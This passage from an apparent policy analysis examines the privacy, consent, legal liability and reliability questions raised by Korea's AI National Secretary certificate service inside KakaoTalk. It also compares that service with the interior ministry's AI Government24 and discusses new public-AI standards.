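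The overlap is hardest to justify within the interior ministry, which is responsible for both the AI National Secretary and AI Government24. There is a good case for keeping a government website for people who don't want to use a private company's app. But the ministry could use the same document descriptions, eligibility answers and test requests for both services, so that improvements to one also benefit the other.

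## Personal data, mistakes and dependence on private platforms

Someone who asks KakaoTalk for a resident registration certificate shares information with Kakao, the ministry and usually a company that checks identities. The certificate is the most sensitive item and probably the best protected. It is harder to find out what happens to the recording of the request and the conversation around it.

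### What a spoken request leaves behind

| Record | What it may reveal | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recording | The request, the speaker's voice and anyone talking nearby | Kakao or a speech-recognition supplier, if either keeps it |
| Transcript | Which document the person wants, and sometimes why | Kakao |
| Authentication data | Name, date of birth, phone number, and the time and result of the check | The authentication provider; the issuing system receives the result |
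| Certificate | Address and household members | The ministry's certificate system and the user's electronic wallet, then any recipient |
| Conversation log | The whole exchange, including answers that appear in the chat | Kakao and the user's phone |

The entry for the certificate follows the government's documented system. The others are inferences from how messaging and voice services normally work.

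A request can reveal things that the certificate does not. A person who says "I need my certificate for a *jeonse* loan" has also told Kakao about the loan. A year of such requests could suggest a house move, a new job or money trouble, even if Kakao never saw the contents of a certificate.

Encryption and access logs protect certificates stored in the electronic wallet, but the pension services show a person's contributions in the chat, so this data may become part of the conversation log unless Kakao handles it separately. As the ministry adds services that answer in the chat, more government data could end up outside the wallet's protections.

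The audio recording is the easiest record to do without, because the agent needs only the words. Kakao could delete the audio once it has a transcript, or the phone could transcribe the command and send no audio. Developers do need recordings of older people and dialect speakers to improve speech recognition for them, but Kakao could ask volunteers for these and delete everyone else's.

### What Kakao has told users

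On its general privacy page, Kakao acknowledges that a full privacy policy can be hard to understand and promises clear information about what data it collects and how it processes that data. These statements describe Kakao's data handling in general and are not terms for the AI National Secretary.

Kakao's March and May announcements about the service did not cover whether Kakao keeps recordings, how long it keeps transcripts, or whether it uses requests to train Kanana or personalise its other services. It is also unclear whether deleting the chat from a phone deletes Kakao's copy.

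People were already suspicious of Kakao before the pilot opened. About a month earlier, rumours spread that from 11 February the company would collect activity logs and usage patterns without consent, according to Financial News' *If I didn't turn this 'thing' off, will all my personal data* (2026). Some users believed that anyone who had not rejected KakaoTalk's updated terms by then would have all their personal information stolen. The rumours are evidence that people distrusted Kakao, but they don't establish what data it collected. A public service inside KakaoTalk gains access to the app's huge audience but also becomes subject to that distrust.

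Kakao's later assurances were fairly general. In September, Kim Se-ung told 정 that the company had internal policies for managing data and was checking security closely. Kim was discussing Kakao's part in AI for All, not the AI National Secretary.

In October, Kakao's chief technology officer, Song Jae-ha, described Project Mosaic, a system that connects scattered records of a user's experiences so that AI can use them as context. In *카카오 "AI로 다음 10년도 연결"⋯'말하면 척척' 카톡 AI 비서 12월 시범 운영*, 정 (2026) reported Song's example of someone who buys children's shoes for a niece or nephew. The AI should not conclude that the buyer likes children's shoes, so the system separates facts from interpretations and records where and when each fact arose. Song also said Kakao would improve its safety system so that agents plan and act only within the limits the user has agreed to.

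Separating facts from interpretations would also help with certificates, since people often request them for reasons that an AI could easily misread. But it would be safer to keep certificate requests out of a general memory. Kakao did not say that Project Mosaic uses data from the AI National Secretary, and it would be wrong to assume so.

### AI Government24's safeguards

The ministry has disclosed more about AI Government24, its own conversational search service. During the pilot, the ministry found users swearing at the AI, making illegal requests and trying to manipulate it through prompts, 한 reported in June. It then added a guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions. The system also masks personal and sensitive information as users enter it and deletes it as soon as the conversation ends.

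Masking normally replaces details such as resident registration numbers with symbols before the software processes or stores the text. It works best on information with a fixed format. A sentence such as "my husband lost his job at the shipyard last month" contains no number to mask, but it could identify someone in a small town.

The deletion probably doesn't cover everything a user types. At the June briefing, the ministry described a misspelt question from a 70-year-old who lived alone, and it had worked out what share of queries were full sentences. It must have kept some text or detailed records, perhaps after removing identifying details. Keeping such records is a reasonable way to improve a service, but "deleted after the conversation" could make users think nothing remains.

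AI Government24 also withholds an answer when a question matches the official data on procedures and services too weakly. Such systems usually calculate a similarity score *s* and answer only if

*s* ≥ *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that the developers choose. A higher threshold prevents more invented answers but also turns away more people with genuine questions. If the ministry adds better voice features, it will need to test this carefully, because errors in a transcript can lower the score. People whose speech the software recognises poorly could then receive more refusals.

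The threshold also does little to prevent some ordinary mistakes. "Certificate" and "extract" both closely match real documents, so the system could choose the wrong one with high confidence.

It is not known whether the KakaoTalk service has the same protections. Kakao has confirmed that it uses a guardrail, Kanana Safeguard, but not that it masks personal details, deletes them after each conversation or refuses to answer when a match is weak. The ministry is responsible for both services, but they run on different software, so one may lack safeguards that the other has.

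Adapting a search service's safeguards to KakaoTalk would also take some work. People expect a KakaoTalk conversation to stay in their chat list, and an agent that books a sports court may need the user's name and phone number, which a search service can mask.

### Consent and the Personal Information Protection Act

The Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 2011, covers companies and public bodies. They need a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to process personal data. They must collect only the data their purpose requires, keep it secure and destroy it when they no longer need it, unless another law requires them to keep it.

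Most of these duties fall on the "personal information controller", broadly the organisation that processes the data for its own work. A controller can hire a contractor to handle data, but it must supervise the contractor and tell people about the arrangement. The ministry could be the controller for the whole AI National Secretary, with Kakao as its contractor, or Kakao could be the controller for the conversation and the ministry for the certificate. Users need to know which arrangement applies because it determines whom to ask for a copy of their data or its deletion.

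The Act's stricter rules for sensitive information would apply if Kakao turned a recording into a voiceprint to identify the speaker, but normally not if it only worked out what the person had said. Jinsoon Song's 2022 proposal to use voice characteristics in identity checks would therefore raise a harder privacy question than the May update does.

Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the Personal Information Protection Commission, argued in September 2026 that one-time consent is not enough for AI agents. According to Financial News, Song said organisations must keep checking whether an AI is carrying out its assigned tasks and using its powers properly, and be able to prove it.

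Song's argument fits the AI National Secretary well. People filling in a conventional form can see what they are sending, whereas someone using an agent consents before making any requests, and the agent then selects the data each one needs. The service can also change after the user consents. A person who signed up in May to get certificates and book tennis courts should not find in September that the same agreement covers their pension record.

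Asking for consent before every step would not solve the problem, because people soon learn to press "agree" without reading. Song's approach puts more of the burden on the organisation. Financial News took this approach to mean that people should be able to see what they have authorised and how an assistant has used their government data. A simple history could show each request, the data involved and the recipient. This history would itself be sensitive, so Kakao and the ministry would have to limit who could see it.

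### The AI Basic Act and high-impact AI

The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). It requires companies to tell people in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and to label what generative AI produces.

Both duties should be fairly easy to meet here. The name "AI National Secretary" already makes it clear that the service uses AI, and Kakao can mark the agent's replies as AI-generated. The certificate needs no such label because its text comes from government records. Kakao should keep that difference clear, since a bank might hesitate to accept an address record that appeared to be written by a language model.

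Operators of high-impact AI have further duties, including managing risks, being able to explain results and providing human oversight. The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields. These fields include healthcare, hiring, loan assessment and decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as whether someone qualifies for a public service.

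The AI National Secretary's functions fit this definition to different degrees:

| Function | The AI's part in a decision about rights | Likely to be high-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a tennis court | None | No |
| Issuing a person's own certificate | Interprets the request; conventional systems decide whether to issue it | Probably not |
| Advising whether someone can obtain a certificate | May discourage a person who is entitled to it | Arguable, if a language model gives the advice |
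| Checking eligibility for voluntary pension enrolment | Depends on whether Kanana or the pension agency's system supplies the answer | Arguable |

An ordinary certificate request is probably outside the high-impact category because the AI does not decide who is entitled to the document. The best counterargument is that wrongly telling users they can't get a certificate has much the same effect as an official refusal if they believe it. Kakao could weaken this argument by basing eligibility answers on fixed rules and directing people to an office when the answer is no. A company can also ask the science ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, which would be more authoritative than an outside interpretation of the definition.

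Two proposed amendments are more relevant to a certificate agent than the high-impact rules. A 25 June bill from Kim Hyun and 11 other lawmakers would require companies to set an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risk of faults or security problems when it connects to outside systems. A 21 July bill from Chae Hyun-il and 11 others would require public bodies to review security before using AI, control the AI's access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data. The National Assembly had not passed either bill by early August.

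### An agent that files the wrong application

Suppose a woman asks the AI National Secretary to enrol her in the national pension on a monthly income of 3 million won. The software transcribes this as 4 million, and she approves the application without noticing. The mistake costs her 95,000 won a month, or 570,000 won after six months.

Her loss is less than 570,000 won, because higher contributions normally lead to a higher pension. She probably most wants the pension agency to correct the record and return or credit the difference. If the agency agreed, nobody would need to establish who was at fault. But the agency would see a valid application with her approval on it, and she would have to explain why it was wrong.

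She could also seek compensation from Kakao. She would generally need to show that Kakao had broken its agreement with her or failed to take reasonable care, and that this had caused her loss. Kakao could reply that she had approved the application. Her case would be much stronger if the approval screen had shown only the contribution, not the income. Kakao's terms might limit its liability, but Korean law does not let a company use standard terms to escape liability for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence.

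A claim against the agency would usually be harder, because it had processed the application it received. It would be easier if the agency's own system had supplied a wrong figure or failed to act on a correction request made promptly.

The woman would have an easier case if the mistake had been a data breach, such as sending her certificate to the wrong bank, because the Personal Information Protection Act requires the organisation responsible for the data to show that it was not at fault. For an ordinary wrong application, the person who suffered the loss generally has to prove fault, although most of the evidence is on the company's computers.

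In November 2026, experts cited by Financial News wanted the government to decide, before AI for All opened, what the AI company and the public body would each be responsible for if an AI gave wrong information or filed an application the user did not intend. They also wanted users to know where to object and how to obtain redress. AI for All is a separate service, but the woman's case would raise the same questions there.

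Parliament had discussed the problem a few weeks earlier. *모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나* (서 and 안, 2026) reported that on 23 October the lawmaker Kim Jang-kyom gave the example of an older person who receives wrong advice about the basic pension. Kim pointed out that each AI for All service involves several companies and models. Citing the National Assembly Research Service, Kim said the state would find it difficult to compensate users directly, even though the government's role might lead them to expect it. A product called the "National Secretary" could easily create the same expectation.

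Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, replied that each service has an operator, however many models it uses, and promised to clarify how the companies would share responsibility. The ministry later gave a written reply, which 서 (2026) reported on 6 November in *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진*. The ministry planned to discuss terms of use under which the companies would receive and investigate complaints and deal with compensation. It would also consider letting users see or obtain the usage records they need to prove a loss.

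This would help users, who would at least know where to complain. But the company would investigate its own mistake, and Kim wanted access to records to be a legal right instead of a recommendation. The plan also came from the science ministry and does not automatically apply to the interior ministry's AI National Secretary.

### Whether pressing "confirm" should settle the matter

Park Tae-woong, who heads the public-sector group of the National AI Strategy Committee, said at a conference on 12 November that a company should not avoid responsibility just because it had disclosed its use of AI or the user had pressed "confirm" (안, 2026, *AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?*). Park wanted the agent's provider and the payment company to take responsibility first when a transaction goes beyond the user's explicit instructions.

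A proposed AI user-protection law would require agents to stay within their assigned powers, check with users before important actions, record what they do and let users stop them immediately. If an agent acted without confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume that the provider was negligent. 서 (2026) reported in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* that researchers presented these ideas at a policy forum on 30 November. The proposals had not become law by early December.

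The presumption would give little help to the woman who enrolled with the wrong income, because she confirmed the application. Park's approach would help her more, because she never asked for 4 million won. A workable rule would probably have to consider whether the confirmation screen gave her a fair chance to catch the mistake.

Industry representatives at the forum worried about overlapping laws. One said that service providers could become liable for technical features they could not change. That is a fair concern for a small company that rents another firm's language model, but it is less persuasive for the AI National Secretary, because Kakao develops both Kanana and KakaoTalk.

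Keeping evidence of what users asked for is a more awkward problem, because it conflicts with privacy. If Kakao deleted every conversation immediately, a user might have no way to prove what they had requested. Keeping every recording would create a large store of voices and private circumstances. Kakao could reduce the conflict by keeping only the instruction sent to the government system, the details shown for approval and the time of each action. This record would prove that the application used 4 million won, but not that she had said 3 million, unless she had kept the transcript or a copy of the recording.

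The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government-funded research body, is drafting a guide on what agent providers should tell their users. Its eight items include the agent's powers, when it needs approval, which outside services it connects to, how to see the agent's past actions and how to seek redress. The institute did not expect to publish the guide in 2026. *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026) reported on 26 November, 19 days before the launch, that the government agency running AI for All was still discussing privacy and safety measures with the three groups.

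### The government's standards for public AI

A law on AI and data in public administration took effect on 28 August 2026, giving public bodies a legal basis for using AI in policy and decisions. Critics thought its protections were incomplete. 헤럴드경제 reported that the procedures for explanation, objection and human review were inadequate, and ZDNet Korea said it was still unclear who would be finally responsible for an AI's judgement. At a meeting on 1 September, administrative-law scholars argued that public AI must be explainable and open to objection, according to 전자신문.

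The government began to respond before the law took effect. On 25 August the interior ministry told the cabinet that it would introduce ethics standards and impact assessments for public AI, 박 reported. It completed the ethics standards on 1 October. Public bodies may use AI to help select welfare recipients, decide on permits or predict risks, but people must make the final judgement and bear responsibility for it, according to 뉴스핌's *공공 AI가 복지·인허가 판단해도 최종 책임은 '사람'* (2026). 이데일리 adds that public bodies are to have a system for people to review and intervene in AI judgements, and a way to compensate for errors.

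Impact assessments have moved more slowly. These examine how an AI system could affect people, ideally before they start using it. In late September, ZDNet Korea listed them among the tasks of a new arrangement for coordinating AI and data policy across government. An assessment of the AI National Secretary would be useful if it covered spoken requests from older people and the full route their data takes.

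The ministry added two more sets of rules in November:

| Measure | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics standards | People keep final responsibility and can correct errors | Final since 1 October |
| Impact assessments | Public bodies examine the effects of AI | In preparation |
| Rule on AI service lists | Public bodies keep and publish lists of services that use AI | In force |
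| Design standards | The AI states its role and limits; users confirm data sharing and important choices | Announced on 24 November |

*행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련* (강, 2026) describes the rule on lists, and *AI가 안내하고 국민이 선택한다…행안부, 공공 AI 서비스 기준 마련* (한, 2026) describes the design standards.

The design standards suit the AI National Secretary better than the ethics standards do. The ethics standards mainly address officials who rely on AI to make decisions about other people. When a KakaoTalk user requests a certificate, no official normally reads the request, so only the user can notice a misunderstanding. Telling users what the agent can do and showing them important choices addresses that risk.

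The ministry can set standards for public bodies, but how far they bind Kakao is a separate question. The ministry could write the same requirements into its agreements with private companies, and publishing those parts of the agreements would help users.

A September bill from Cha Ji-ho and 11 other lawmakers would go further. It would give people the right to access public AI services without discrimination and to demand an explanation or review of an AI's judgement, ZDNet Korea reported. The right to a review would be valuable to someone refused a benefit, but someone who received the wrong certificate would usually need only a quick way to cancel it and ask again.

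### When Kakao or the government's computers fail

On 15 October 2022 a fire at a data centre in Pangyo cut the power to many of Kakao's servers. KakaoTalk stopped working, along with Kakao's payment, taxi and login services. Messaging began to return after about ten hours, but full recovery took more than five days. Kakao had standby servers elsewhere, but the tools it needed to switch to them were in the Pangyo centre. It has since opened its own data centre in Ansan.

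The government had a longer failure three years later. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at the state data centre in Daejeon, run by the interior ministry's National Information Resources Service, stopped 709 government systems, including Government24. Government24 returned within days, but restoring every system took 95 days, until 30 December. The ministry signed its October agreement with Kakao and Naver during the repairs.

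A KakaoTalk request depends on Kakao, an authentication provider and the government's issuing system. Suppose each of them works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently. All three will be working

0.999³ ≈ 99.7%

of the time, which leaves about 26 hours a year when the user can't get a certificate.

A government website with the same reliability would also have 26 hours of failures. But if a person can use either KakaoTalk or the website, the time without a certificate falls to about 17.5 hours, nearly all of it from failures in authentication or the issuing system. These illustrative figures show why KakaoTalk can protect people against a broken website but not against a fire that stops the issuing system.

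Real failures are also less independent than assumed in the calculation. The Daejeon fire stopped the government's main website and many of the systems behind it on the same day. A failure at Kakao could also affect Government24 users who rely on a Kakao certificate to prove their identity, so a second authentication method is worth setting up in advance. People can get a certificate at a community centre without a smartphone, but the staff there also need the government's computers to issue it.

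The service also depends on Kakao's commercial decisions, since the company can redesign KakaoTalk, change its terms or lose interest in a service that earns no money. 최 and 윤 reported similar doubts about whether the AI for All companies could keep their services free after government support ends. The ministry is partly protected because Naver offers the same basic functions and the government keeps the records and the issuing system. If Kakao withdrew, people would lose a convenient way to request certificates, but the ministry could still issue them.

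KakaoTalk is already on almost every phone, while many older people have trouble finding the right government website or app. That is a good reason to offer the service on KakaoTalk, provided the ministry also maintains Government24, kiosks and staffed offices. People should have these alternatives if they don't want Kakao to know which documents they need, or when KakaoTalk is down.
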